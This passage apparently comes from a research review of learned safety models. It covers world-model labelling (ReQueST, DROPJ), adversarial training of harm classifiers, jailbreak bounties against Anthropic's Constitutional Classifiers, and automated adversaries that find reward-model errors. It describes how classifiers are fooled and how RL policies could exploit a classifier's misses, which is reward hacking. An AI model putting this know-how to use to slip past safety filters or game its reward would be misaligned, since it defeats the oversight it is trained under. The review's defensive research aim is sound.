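where $p(\tau)$ is the trajectory's likelihood under the world model and $\lambda$ sets how realistic it has to be. $J$ measures how useful a label is likely to be, and the method uses four versions of it. Two look for uncertainty and novelty. Another looks for a high predicted reward, to find behaviour that the reward model overrates. The last looks for a low predicted reward, because unsafe states are otherwise rare in the data.

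To find a cost model's false negatives, developers could search for imagined trajectories with high reward and low predicted cost. They could also search for trajectories with high predicted cost, which would show labellers the false positives that the policy avoids.

On the two-dimensional map with a trap, ReQueST's reward model learned to recognise all the unsafe states, and its agents never entered the trap. Agents that relied on labels from real trajectories failed 75% of the time. The search also exposed an early error in the reward model. The first labelled examples showed the agent moving up and right towards the goal, so the model predicted even higher rewards further in that direction. The search for high predicted rewards soon produced states in the far corner, which the user labelled neutral, and those labels corrected the model's predictions.

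The conditions in this experiment were unusually favourable to ReQueST. A program simulated the user, the researchers wrote the rules of movement by hand instead of learning them, and an imagined step could jump to any point on the map. The agents also started far from the trap in training but next to it in testing. When they started in the same place in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than labelling real trajectories, and sometimes did worse.

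The researchers also tried the method on a car racing game, using a world model learned from images. Leaving out the search for low predicted rewards did the most harm in this game. They trained the world model on random driving, so the car may have entered unsafe states while they collected the data.

### A test with real people

Rahtz and colleagues tested ReQueST in a 3D arena with human data. The agent had to eat apples without falling off the edge or, in another version, without touching two red blocks.

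Twenty contractors, who were told to avoid the dangers, explored the arena for a total of 160 hours, and the researchers trained a world model on the recordings. Contractors then spent 10 hours scoring imagined video clips by drawing a curve of how well the agent was doing at each moment. They scored 500 clips of random movement, then 200 that the method had optimised for high or low predicted reward.

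| Agent in the arena with open edges | Apples eaten, out of 3 | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | 2 | 3 to 20 times fewer than standard reinforcement learning |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 3 | More than 900 during training, at best |
| Random movement | 1 | In about half of test episodes |

All the violations during ReQueST's training were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. When the researchers removed the recordings that contained violations and repeated the process, the agent's safety didn't change significantly, so the world model didn't need examples of actual falls.

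One reason may be that contractors gave the lowest score as soon as the agent came close to an edge. This works only if people can see the danger coming. Rahtz and colleagues contrast the edge with a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where the situation changes from safe to unsafe almost instantly.

Both ReQueST experiments used reward models that gave danger a low reward, with no separate cost limit. Rahtz and colleagues say a comparison with a learned constraint would be valuable. The main benefit should carry over to cost models, because imagined states can be labelled safe or unsafe just as easily, but the human time needed might differ. When contractors used simple labels instead of curves, the agent barely managed to eat one apple, mainly because few of the random clips showed an apple being eaten.

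### What a poor world model hides

A labeller can judge only what the world model shows. In the arena experiments, apples sometimes flickered in and out of view, and long clips could degrade into a jumble of colours. Contractors had instructions to score a clip zero, which is neutral, if it became too blurry to follow, so a danger hidden by the blur would have received a neutral score.

The world model can also produce a clear picture that is wrong. If the red blocks were out of view at the start of an episode, it could place them in arbitrary positions, so the researchers started the agent where it would see the blocks.

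The opposite error, omitting a real obstacle from the imagined trajectory, would be more dangerous. The labeller would correctly mark the trajectory as safe, and the reward or cost model would correctly learn that an empty path is safe. The agent would then plan a route through the real obstacle. More labels on imagined clips couldn't fix this, because the labels would already be correct.

The same problem limits testing before deployment. Developers could in principle run the finished agent in the world model and count its violations, but Rahtz and colleagues say that their world models didn't stay coherent for long enough, or match the real arena closely enough. The reward model's error on held-out clips also predicted the agent's performance poorly. They therefore chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the real arena, which they acknowledge wouldn't be possible for a dangerous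 real-world task.

### Recent methods based on world models

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) argue that ReQueST takes too much computation and keeps the user answering questions for a long time. In their method, DROPJ, a person plays inside the world model for a few minutes and can crash without consequences. A user then compares pairs of clips from these sessions and can give safety as the reason for a preference.

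A label is stronger when the user's reason is safety. In one example, the target probability is 0.75 if the user prefers a clip for an ordinary reason and 1 if they prefer it because the other clip is unsafe. In driving experiments with real users, DROPJ greatly reduced computation, and the safety reasons could make the deployed agent significantly safer, though they sometimes worsened performance or other aspects of safety.

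DROPJ collects its clips only once, so it relies on the player's judgement about what is worth trying instead of ReQueST's search for errors. If the agent later plans a kind of behaviour the player never tried, there is no further round in which to label it. Kazantzidis and colleagues note that imagined training in general doesn't rule out violations after deployment, because the reward model may not capture every safety requirement.

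Other recent work predicts danger within the world model. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) trains a driving policy on imagined trajectories, with a predicted cost and probability of safety at each step. *SafeDojo* (2026) combines a video world model with a learned safety signal for robots to prevent violations in the real world. A policy trained this way can exploit mistakes in either the safety predictions or the world model.

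*When World Models Lie* (2026) adapts safety filters, which override a policy's dangerous actions, using feedback on the world model's errors. Its tests use a simulated car and a simulated robot arm. Such feedback requires the agent to act and compare the result with the prediction, so it can reveal a mistake only after the agent has begun to act on it.

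## Does training a harm classifier on the harms it missed make new misses harder to find?

A cost model for text, usually called a harm classifier, can be tested safely. A person writes a dangerous passage, gives it to the classifier and reads the score. The equivalent test on a real robot would mean steering it into danger. In adversarial training with human searchers, developers pay people to find harmful text that the classifier scores as safe, add those misses to its training data with correct labels, and ask the same people to search again. In the experiments so far, this usually made misses harder to find, but the searchers kept finding them.

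### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried to build a text filter that would almost never fail. A language model, the generator, read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. A smaller model, the classifier, estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury to a character. An injury was anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death. If the estimated probability was above a threshold, the system threw the sentence away and the generator tried again, up to 100 times.

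The threshold could be very strict because a story can continue in many harmless ways. The researchers asked people to compare filtered and unfiltered sentences, then chose the lowest threshold that had little effect on quality. The system therefore rejected any sentence that the classifier rated more than about 0.2% likely to be injurious. The filter also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but readers preferred the filtered text in just over 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no loss in quality. So many false positives would be unacceptable for a robot with only one safe route to its goal.

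The researchers then ran three rounds of search:

1. **Manual search.** Contractors wrote injurious passages and checked the scores until they had one that the classifier rated below 5%. This gave 1,492 training examples.
2. **Paraphrasing.** GPT-3, a large language model, reworded the contractors' examples. The researchers kept the versions that the classifier still accepted, which gave 12,514 more.
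3. **Tool-assisted search.** Contractors edited passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score. This gave 4,904 examples.

Labellers checked every example and judged many harmless, including about four-fifths of the paraphrases. The researchers also trained on the harmless examples, labelled as such. After each round, they trained a new classifier, replacing some ordinary examples with an equal number of new ones, so any improvement came from the kind of data and not the amount.

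The table compares the first classifier with the last. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Trained on ordinary data only | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Misses among 2,447 injurious passages in ordinary test data | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless passages rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Average time to find a miss without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| Average time to find a miss with the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

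Search time roughly doubled whether or not contractors used the tool. The researchers also tested each classifier on the passages contractors had found against the others. A classifier misses every passage found against itself, by definition, but later classifiers missed fewer of the passages found against earlier ones. Passages that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones nearly as often. Most of the final classifier's errors therefore seem to have been there from the start, which suggests that retraining removed some errors without creating many new ones.

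### What a doubled search time means

If each attempt takes a time $t$ and succeeds with probability $p$, the average time to find a miss is

$$T=\frac{t}{p}$$

When $T$ doubles, $p$ halves, so a searcher who makes twice as many attempts finds as many misses as before. Ten contractors working eight hours a day with the tool would find about 370 misses a day in the first classifier and about 185 in the last. The search time would have to double about 12 more times before one person needed a working year to find a miss.

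A better search tool also cancelled most of the gain from retraining. Contractors needed 44 minutes to fool the retrained classifier without the tool and 26 minutes with it, compared with 20 minutes to fool the original classifier without the tool. Developers who measure search time with weak tools could therefore overestimate a classifier's reliability.

Search time also depends on who is searching and what counts as a miss. The contractors tended to submit borderline cases, such as an injury that the text only implied, and did so more as the classifier improved. One researcher rated ten misses from each classifier, without knowing which classifier each came from, and found those from the later classifiers somewhat less severe. But a member of the research team, using the tool for about an hour, found a missed passage in which a character plainly dies. The contractors' milder examples therefore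 didn't show that the worst errors were gone.

In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022, posted as dmz), Ziegler says the project fell well short of its aim and the original announcement was too positive. He suspects the classifier partly learned to recognise the style of the contractors' examples, which would slow down the same contractors without protecting against anyone else. Manual search time doubled, which suggests the classifier learned more than the marks left by the tool, although its training data also included manual examples.

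According to the same post, the classifier had hardly learned the tool-assisted examples. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, rather than 0.2%, it classified more than 99% of the tool-assisted validation examples as harmless, although most were injurious. Retraining may have raised their scores just enough to cross the 0.2% threshold.

### Why the ordinary test set hardly changed

Labellers marked 2,447 of the 100,033 passages in the ordinary test set as injurious, and the first classifier missed only two of them. If retraining had halved the true miss rate, the expected number of misses would have fallen from two to one, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, the researchers would have needed over two million labelled passages, more than 20 times as many as they had.

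An injury would get through the complete system in an estimated 3.0 of every 100,000 accepted sentences with the first classifier and 2.2 with the last, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost entirely.

At that rate, someone reading the first system's output would come across an injury about once in 33,000 sentences, yet a contractor with the tool could find a miss in 13 minutes. The first figure comes from a test set of text the generator normally writes, and the second from text the contractors wrote to fool the classifier. A cost model can improve on one kind of text without improving on the other.

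### Do later rounds help more than earlier ones?

Ziegler thinks more frequent updates might have worked better. Redwood updated the classifier only once while contractors gathered examples with the tool, and many contractors used the same few tactics repeatedly. Three other studies retrained their models after every round.

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that a classifier would accept. Workers could score up to five points and had two tries at each. Each round supplied 1,000 offensive examples for retraining. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) ran four rounds with 20 trained annotators, who wrote about 10,000 entries per round, some hateful and some harmless.

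| Measure of the searchers' success | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 5 (Dinan and colleagues) | 4.56 | 2.56 | 1.6 | 2.89 |
| All entries misclassified (Vidgen and colleagues) | 54.7% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 27.7% |
| Hateful entries missed (Vidgen and colleagues) | 49.2% | 29.7% | 35.1% | 31.7% |

In the experiment by Dinan and colleagues, the rise in round 4 came from a change of task. Workers now wrote replies within a conversation, and some replies are offensive only because of what came before them. The classifier read each message alone, so it couldn't have detected these replies even with more labelled messages to train on. Giving a new classifier the conversation as well raised its F1 score from 59.0 to 66.4. (F1 combines the share of offensive messages that the classifier catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.) Likewise,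 if a cost model's inputs leave out what makes a state dangerous, more labels won't help, and the developers have to change the inputs.

Retraining also increased false positives. On the Wikipedia comments used to train the original classifier, the share of offensive comments it caught rose from 82% to 86% over the three single-message rounds, but the share of its warnings that were correct fell from 85% to 71%. Redwood's retrained classifier showed no such increase in false positives.

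In the hate-speech study, the total error rate levelled off after round 3, but the share of hateful entries missed was higher in rounds 3 and 4 than in round 2. (The paper's text swaps the hateful and harmless figures for some rounds, but only the table's figures match the totals.) That share is the false-negative rate, which matters more for a cost model than the total error rate. Its rise doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier got worse, because the annotators gained experience and, from round 3, based their entries on real hateful material. The fall between rounds 1 and 2 is also hard to interpret, because half of the later entries were small edits that annotators wrote without seeing the classifier's response.

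Fixed test sets avoid some of these problems. Vidgen and colleagues kept a test set from each round and ran every classifier on all of them. This table gives F1 scores averaged over hateful and harmless entries:

| Classifier | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any adversarial data | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| After round 1 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
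| After round 2 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| After round 3 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

Training on the round 1 entries doubled the score on similar entries but did not improve it on those from rounds 3 and 4. Adding the round 2 data improved the score on every test set, and adding the round 3 data helped little further. Round 2 was the first to include small edits that turned hateful entries into harmless ones or the reverse, so the variety of the data may have mattered more than the number of rounds.

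On HateCheck, a separate set of 3,728 test entries, accuracy rose from 60% for the first classifier to 95% for the last. Vidgen and colleagues warn that this test isn't fully independent, because the annotators in round 2 had a list of known weaknesses similar to those HateCheck tests. An early update can also make a classifier flag too much harmless text. The classifier trained after round 1 correctly labelled 91% of the hateful entries but only 67% of the harmless ones, compared with 95% and 93% for the final classifier.

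In the longest of these experiments, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, 2021) trained models to decide whether a statement follows from a short passage, rather than to detect harm. Over 20 rounds, one group of crowdworkers wrote statements without seeing any model, a second wrote them to fool a fixed model, and a third wrote them to fool a model that the researchers retrained after each round.

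Workers fooled the retrained model less often over time, while their success rate against the fixed model stayed roughly constant. Tired or bored workers would have become less successful against both models, so the difference suggests that the retraining itself made new misses harder to find.

For the first four rounds, however, the ordinary statements produced the most accurate model on a test written by experts. After 20 rounds, the model trained on adversarial statements written against the retrained model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements. Its accuracy was still only 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people, despite about 700 training examples for each of ten passages. On two outside test sets, none of the training methods gave a clear improvement.

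A developer with money for only two or three rounds might therefore do better with ordinary labels, at least for average accuracy. Each adversarial example also costs about twice as much as an ordinary one. But if the cost model already performs well on ordinary data, labelling more of that data would turn up very few misses to learn from, as Redwood's test set shows.

### How developers update deployed classifiers

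Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, has published two papers on classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both papers mainly address universal jailbreaks, where a single strategy gets past the safeguards on most questions in a dangerous field.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. Developers write a constitution, a set of rules defining which content is allowed and which is forbidden. A language model generates examples of both kinds, and the classifiers train on them. Another language model writes simulated attacks based on known techniques, which also go into the training data. When a new threat appears, developers can revise the rules, generate new examples and retrain.

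The company invited 405 people to attack an early prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody found a single strategy that got the model to answer all ten test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused many harmless requests. A later version, different from the one these people attacked, increased refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. It blocked over 95% of simulated attacks, compared with 14% without classifiers.

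Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the earlier design further in *Constitutional Classifiers++* and found weaknesses. That design used one classifier to read the user's request and another to read the model's answer, and some harmful exchanges looked harmless when the classifiers judged the two parts separately. The researchers replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the request and answer together. To save money, they then put a cheaper classifier in front of it that passes on only suspicious exchanges, about 10% of traffic.

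They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Searchers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Computing cost relative to the first system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 1 |
| One classifier that reads both parts | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | about 1.5 |
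| Cheap classifier first | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | about 0.3 |

The rate halved, but the counts are small. At the first system's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities, and chance alone would give two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The third test also used different questions and rewards.

Search times suggest the same thing, but with even less data. Against the separate classifiers, searchers found four attacks that got the model to answer every question in at least half the detail of an unprotected model, after an average of 27 hours by their own account. Against the single classifier, they found one, after 100 hours. No participant in the reward programme found an attack that got the third system to answer all the questions in nearly full detail. However, expert searchers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort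 and automated tools, so the result depended on who was searching, as in Redwood's project.

The final version adds a classifier that uses the language model's internal activity as input and needs very little compute. This version takes less than a fortieth as much compute to run as the single classifier and would refuse about 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of search, nobody found an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

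These results support updating a classifier after a search, but they don't isolate the effect of training on its misses. The first improvement came from changing what the classifier reads. Cunningham and colleagues reused their standard classifier for requests, without special training for the new role. Dinan and colleagues also made progress by adding context. In both cases, the misses helped reveal a design fault that more training examples might not have fixed.

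### From human searchers to a policy

None of these studies trained a policy against the improved classifier. Redwood's generator never changed in response to the filter, so the estimate of two or three injuries per 100,000 sentences applies only to that generator's usual output. If developers used the same classifier as a cost model in reinforcement learning, the policy could learn to produce more of the harmful sentences that the classifier misses.

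Retraining that doubles the time a person needs to find a miss may only briefly delay a policy from finding one. If a contractor makes one edit every ten seconds, the search takes about 78 edits before retraining and 156 after. Suppose each of the policy's responses is a thousand times less likely than one of those edits to find a miss. The first miss would then come after about 78,000 responses with the old classifier and 156,000 with the new one. A training run that generates a million responses a day would reach those totals in about two and four hours.

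A policy also differs from a contractor in what it does after finding a miss. The contractor submits the passage and starts again, but the policy keeps returning to a miss that earns more reward than safe responses, as it did to region C in the three-region example. Redwood's tool cut contractors' search time by about a third to two-fifths, which gives some idea of how much guidance from the score can help. A cost model that outputs only 0 or 1 offers less guidance than one with graded scores, because the policy can't tell when it is getting close to a miss.

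In other respects, a human searcher is a harder test than a policy. The contractors were trying to write harmful text, whereas a policy moves towards harm only if the reward leads there. Many of the misses they found, such as a vague hint at an old injury, might not raise a policy's reward. Getting past a classifier can also make the answer worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on the earlier classifiers, the model's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. A policy that lost that much quality would often get less reward, so training would be unlikely to reinforce the exploit. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that others may reduce quality less, and training for reward would favour those.

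The time people take to find a miss is therefore most useful for comparing two versions of a cost model, with the same searchers, tools and definition of harm. To measure protection during reinforcement learning, developers could train copies of the same policy against the original classifier and the adversarially trained one. Labellers would regularly check random samples of the responses each classifier accepts, to measure how much longer the retrained classifier keeps working and how harmful the policy becomes once it fails.

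## Can an automated adversary find a model's errors before the policy does?

Working without a tool, Redwood's contractors needed 44 minutes on average to find an example that the retrained classifier missed. A language model can write thousands of candidates in that time, so researchers have tried to automate the search. They train or steer a second model, the adversary, to produce bad responses that the learned model scores highly. They then retrain the learned model on these responses, with corrected labels, before training the policy.

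*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed a similar agent in 2016, but its search depended on human judgements. If a person had to judge every candidate, the search would be as slow as before. An automated adversary therefore needs to replace the labeller with a measure of "bad" that a program can compute, and it finds only the errors that this measure can detect.

The main experiments used reward models, where an overrated bad response is the equivalent of a missed danger.

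### Stand-ins for the labeller

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use a second reward model as the stand-in. Their method, Adv-RM, looks for responses that the model under attack scores highly and the second model scores very low. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, judge a response by its source. Their method, REFORM, treats as bad anything written by a language model that has learned to give bad responses. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, damage existing text in ways that shouldn't raise its score, for instance by inserting an irrelevant sentence.

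| Method | What counts as bad | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bukharin and colleagues | A second reward model gives the response a very low score | Those that both reward models make |
| Pathmanathan and Huang | The response comes from a model trained on reversed preferences | Those on responses that this model wouldn't write |
| Tamber and colleagues | The response is a damaged copy of another one | Those that involve other kinds of damage or entirely new responses |

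*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* applies the idea to models that check reasoning step by step. It argues that a checker trained on a fixed set of mistakes falls behind as the model it checks improves.

### Training the adversary by reinforcement learning

Adv-RM's adversary is itself a language model trained by reinforcement learning. Its reward for a response is

$$R_{\text{adv}}=\begin{cases}R_1-\lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1>T\\ R_1-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

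$R_1$ is the score from the reward model under attack, and $R_2$ is the score from the second. The threshold $T$ is the average $R_1$ score of an ordinary language model's responses to the same prompt. The constant $C$ ensures that a response below the threshold always gets a lower reward than one above it.

The weight $\lambda$ is greater than 1 because disagreement alone doesn't reliably indicate a bad response. Suppose the two models score one response at 4 and 1.5, and another at 1 and −1. They disagree more about the first, but both rate it as good. With $\lambda=10$, the adversary's reward is 4 − 15 = −11 for the first response and 1 + 10 = 11 for the second. When Bukharin and colleagues weighted the two models equally, the adversary's success rate fell from 93% to 16%. Without the threshold, it fell to zero.

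One round of adversarial training works as follows:

1. **Attack.** The adversary trains against the current reward model.
2. **Filter.** The method keeps responses that score above the threshold and cause far more disagreement than ordinary responses do.
3. **Label.** It pairs each one with an ordinary response that scores above average, and labels the ordinary response as better. Nobody checks these labels.
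4. **Retrain.** It adds about 1,000 such pairs to the original data and trains a new reward model from scratch.

The researchers stopped after two rounds because the adversary could no longer find errors with this stand-in, but other errors could remain.

In a simulated test, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, called the gold model, stood in for the true judgement and labelled the data for smaller reward models with 8 billion parameters. Under the stricter of two definitions, an attack succeeded if the small model scored the response above average and the gold model scored it almost two standard deviations or more below average. Adv-RM succeeded on every test prompt. The researchers also trained an ordinary policy against the same reward model for three times as long as the training that gave the best results, and only 1.3% of its responses met the definition.

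In the simulation, extreme disagreement between the small models was a good sign of a bad response, but ordinary variation in disagreement was barely related to quality. The correlation between disagreement and the gold model's score was −0.70 among the adversary's responses and only −0.05 among ordinary ones.

Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three large, published reward models. Human judges compared about 50 pairs of responses for each method, without knowing which method had produced them. The table shows how often the reward model gave a higher score to the response that the judges thought was worse.

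| Reward model under attack | Adv-RM | Ordinary policy, trained too long | Example of an overrated response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | Repeats the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 24% | Has gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 18% | Has no punctuation |

For the largest model, people did not judge the adversary's response to be worse in about a fifth of the pairs, so automatic labels would sometimes be wrong. Using a language model as the judge might not help. For the Llama-Nemotron model, Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the attacks, while people confirmed 83%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the adversary's responses may fool language-model judges too.

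The ordinary policy's low rates could mean that the adversary is finding errors long before a policy would, or that it is finding errors a policy would never exploit. Training a new policy against the repaired reward model would show which is true.

In the simulation, the policy's best gold score was only slightly higher with the repaired model, but the score declined much less as training went on. In a separate test with human preference data, the policy kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. The policy would therefore probably have exploited some of the repaired errors. As in the other two papers, the policy trained against a frozen model, so nothing corrected errors that the adversary had missed. The complete process, including policy training, took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224.

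### Steering a model towards errors, one word at a time

REFORM looks for a reward model's errors without training an adversary by reinforcement learning. Pathmanathan and Huang start with a dataset of response pairs where people preferred one response to the other. They train a language model on the same pairs with the preferences reversed, so it learns to write the kind of response that people rejected. They then use the reward model to steer this language model towards responses of this kind that get high scores.

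A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each position $i$, REFORM takes the five tokens that the bad model considers most likely and chooses the token $v$ that maximises

$$r(x,\,y_{<i}v)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{bad}}(v\mid x,y_{<i})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<i}$ is the response so far. The first term is the reward model's score for the text with the new token added. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, keeps the text fluent by favouring tokens to which the bad model assigns high probability. The reward model was trained on complete responses, so its scores for unfinished ones are only approximate.

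The method can also find good responses that score badly, by using a model trained on the original preferences to write responses and steering it towards low scores. In one example, a refusal to help with a cyberattack, written with scattered capitals and misspellings, scored −1.21, while a response that suggested ways to carry out the attack scored 2.08. The dataset's preferred response to this prompt also described how to carry out an attack, and a stand-in learned from such data will inherit its mistakes.

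Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on two safety datasets, Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data and PKU BeaverTails, with reward models built on Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B. They ran a single round. REFORM generated variants of the 5% of training pairs that they expected to influence the reward model most. They kept the variants that reversed the reward model's ranking and trained a new reward model from scratch on about 10% more pairs.

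REFORM was better at finding underrated good responses than random changes or prompts asking a language model to vary particular features. It had no clear advantage in finding overrated bad responses, which matter most for safety, and the simpler methods also worked there. Choosing from ten or more tokens instead of five revealed more of these errors but made the text less readable, so the researchers kept the limit at five.

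To measure robustness, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) padded responses with unnecessary text, or capitalised, repeated or misspelled harmful words. They then recorded how often the reward model stopped ranking the preferred response above the rejected one. The published version of their paper reports an average improvement of 35–45%, although the repaired model was slightly worse with capitalised words. According to the formula in the earlier version, they altered only the preferred response in this test. For a cost model, this tests whether safe responses still look safe after a change of style, but gives little evidence about whether the model misses dangerous ones.

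The researchers then used the repaired model to choose the best of 16 responses, to train a policy with PPO, and to label data for direct preference optimisation. This last method trains a policy on preferred and rejected responses without a reward model in the training loop. In each case, Google's language model Gemini rated the results either as harmful as those from the original reward model or slightly less harmful. The PPO runs stopped early, so they don't show whether the repair delays overoptimisation in longer training.

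### Combining several kinds of damage

Tamber and colleagues say a reward model fails if it scores an edited version of a rejected response above the preferred one, or if adding an irrelevant sentence raises any response's score. These rules don't require a definition of harm or quality. They also apply to search engines, which rank passages by relevance, and the paper tests two kinds of search model as well as reward models.

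The combined method uses four kinds of adversarial training:

- **Simple edits** insert, delete or swap characters and words.
- **Guided token swaps** use the reward model's gradients to find replacements that would raise the score.
- **Internal perturbations** make small changes to the numbers that represent each token inside the model.
- **Inserted sentences** add irrelevant text to a response.

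For the edits, swaps and insertions, training adds a penalty to the usual loss whenever the damaged response $\tilde y$ scores higher than the original $y$:

$$w\,\max\big(0,\;r(x,\tilde y)-r(x,y)\big)^2$$

The weight $w$ sets the strength of the training. The method uses the current reward model to create new damaged text for each batch, with no separate rounds. It can therefore respond quickly to new errors, but each search during training takes a single step.

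The researchers trained reward models based on Llama 3.2 3B on two preference datasets, HelpSteer3 and a Skywork collection, then attacked them with much longer searches. For 100 prompts, they edited each of three rejected responses up to 512 times, trying 256 candidates at each step. The table compares an ordinary reward model with one trained by the combined method at medium strength. A failed search counts as 512 edits.

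| Attack | Success: ordinary | Success: combined | Average edits: ordinary | Average edits: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple edits | 93.3% | 62.7% | 98 | 276 |
| Guided token swaps | 95.3% | 64.7% | 94 | 272 |
| Word swaps suggested by another language model | 99.3% | 97.0% | 49 | 83 |
| One inserted sentence | 2.33% | 0.03% | n/a | n/a |

Word swaps suggested by another language model, which the combined training did not include, still succeeded 97% of the time, although they took more edits. The training therefore protected much better against the kinds of damage it included than against these swaps. Some of the successes may not be errors, because a plausible word swap can make a response better, as Tamber and colleagues note about their single-swap tests.

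Training on inserted sentences alone also gave reward models some protection against edits, but training on internal perturbations did little against inserted sentences. Training on paraphrases helped so little that the researchers left it out of the combined method. But *reWordBench* (2025) found that training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved the damage from altered wording on one group of difficult test questions. The two papers tested different changes, and protection against altered wording doesn't guarantee protection against a long search for errors.

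The length of the adversary's search also affects how robust a model appears. In a test on a search model, adversarial training looked much more effective when the adversary ran a smaller search than when it ran the full one. Larger models aren't necessarily harder to fool. Among three published Skywork reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the 3-billion model was generally the most robust, and inserted sentences fooled the 8-billion model more often than the other two.

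Tamber and colleagues tested the effect on a policy by training Llama 3.1 8B with an ordinary reward model and, separately, with repaired ones. They used two strengths of penalty for moving away from the starting model, and had Gemini 3 Flash compare the resulting policies on 1,774 prompts. Under the stronger penalty, the policy trained with the medium-strength repair won 46.1% of comparisons and the policy trained with the ordinary reward model won 39.9%. Under the weaker one, the figures were 46.3% and 42.6%. Both differences were statistically significant.

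The policies trained on repaired reward models also stayed closer to the starting model. The researchers interpret this as a sign of less reward hacking, which is when a policy raises its score without doing the task better. This evidence is less direct than that from Adv-RM's simulation, where a gold model showed true quality rising and falling during training.

### Does the repair reduce ordinary accuracy?

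Adversarial examples are unusual by design, so training on them could make a reward model worse on ordinary responses. With a moderate amount of adversarial training, the effect was small. The rows of this table use different benchmarks, so they aren't comparable.

| Method and test | Ordinary reward model | Repaired reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Bukharin and colleagues, RewardBench | 83.3% | 84.0% |
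| Pathmanathan and Huang, Helpful-Harmless | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Pathmanathan and Huang, BeaverTails | 68.8% | 67.0% |
| Tamber and colleagues, average of two benchmarks | 63.3% | 62.9% |

REFORM's losses in accuracy amount to about three of the 512 test pairs in one dataset and nine of the 512 in the other, so they could be due to chance. In Adv-RM's simulation, however, the policy did best when the reward model was trained on about 1,000 adversarial examples, and adding more made it worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the examples were too similar and the reward model overfitted to them.

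Tamber and colleagues found that the reward model given their strongest combined training had a higher loss on ordinary held-out data than one given no adversarial training. Policies trained with it were not significantly better than those from the medium-strength version, but they still beat policies trained with the ordinary reward model. Held-out error was again a poor guide to how well a reward model works for training a policy.

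The ordinary data also need to stay in the training set. When Pathmanathan and Huang continued training the finished BeaverTails reward model on the new examples alone, its accuracy fell from 68.75% to 51.51%, hardly better than guessing. Adding a penalty for changing the model's internal representations raised this only to 52.32%. Retraining from scratch on all the data takes more compute but avoided this drop.

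### Errors that fluent adversaries don't reach

Adv-RM's adversary writes natural language and REFORM chooses only among likely tokens, so neither searches much of the space of possible text. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) searched outside natural language and found meaningless text that leading reward models scored above good answers.

Two attacks targeted a Skywork reward model that had ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The more successful one produced gibberish that scored 43.78 on average, compared with 17.48 for answers from OpenAI's GPT-5. All 800 gibberish samples beat GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Random strings of tokens scored −3.42 on average, and none beat GPT-5. The reward model therefore overrated particular patterns rather than gibberish in general. A random sample would almost never contain these patterns, but a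 search guided by the model's scores could find them.

Zhang and colleagues' results show that a reward model can have severe errors outside the region searched by an adversary that writes fluent text. If such an adversary stops finding errors, developers have learned only about the region it searched. Zhang and colleagues did not attack reward models repaired by Adv-RM or REFORM, so their results don't show that those repairs would fail.

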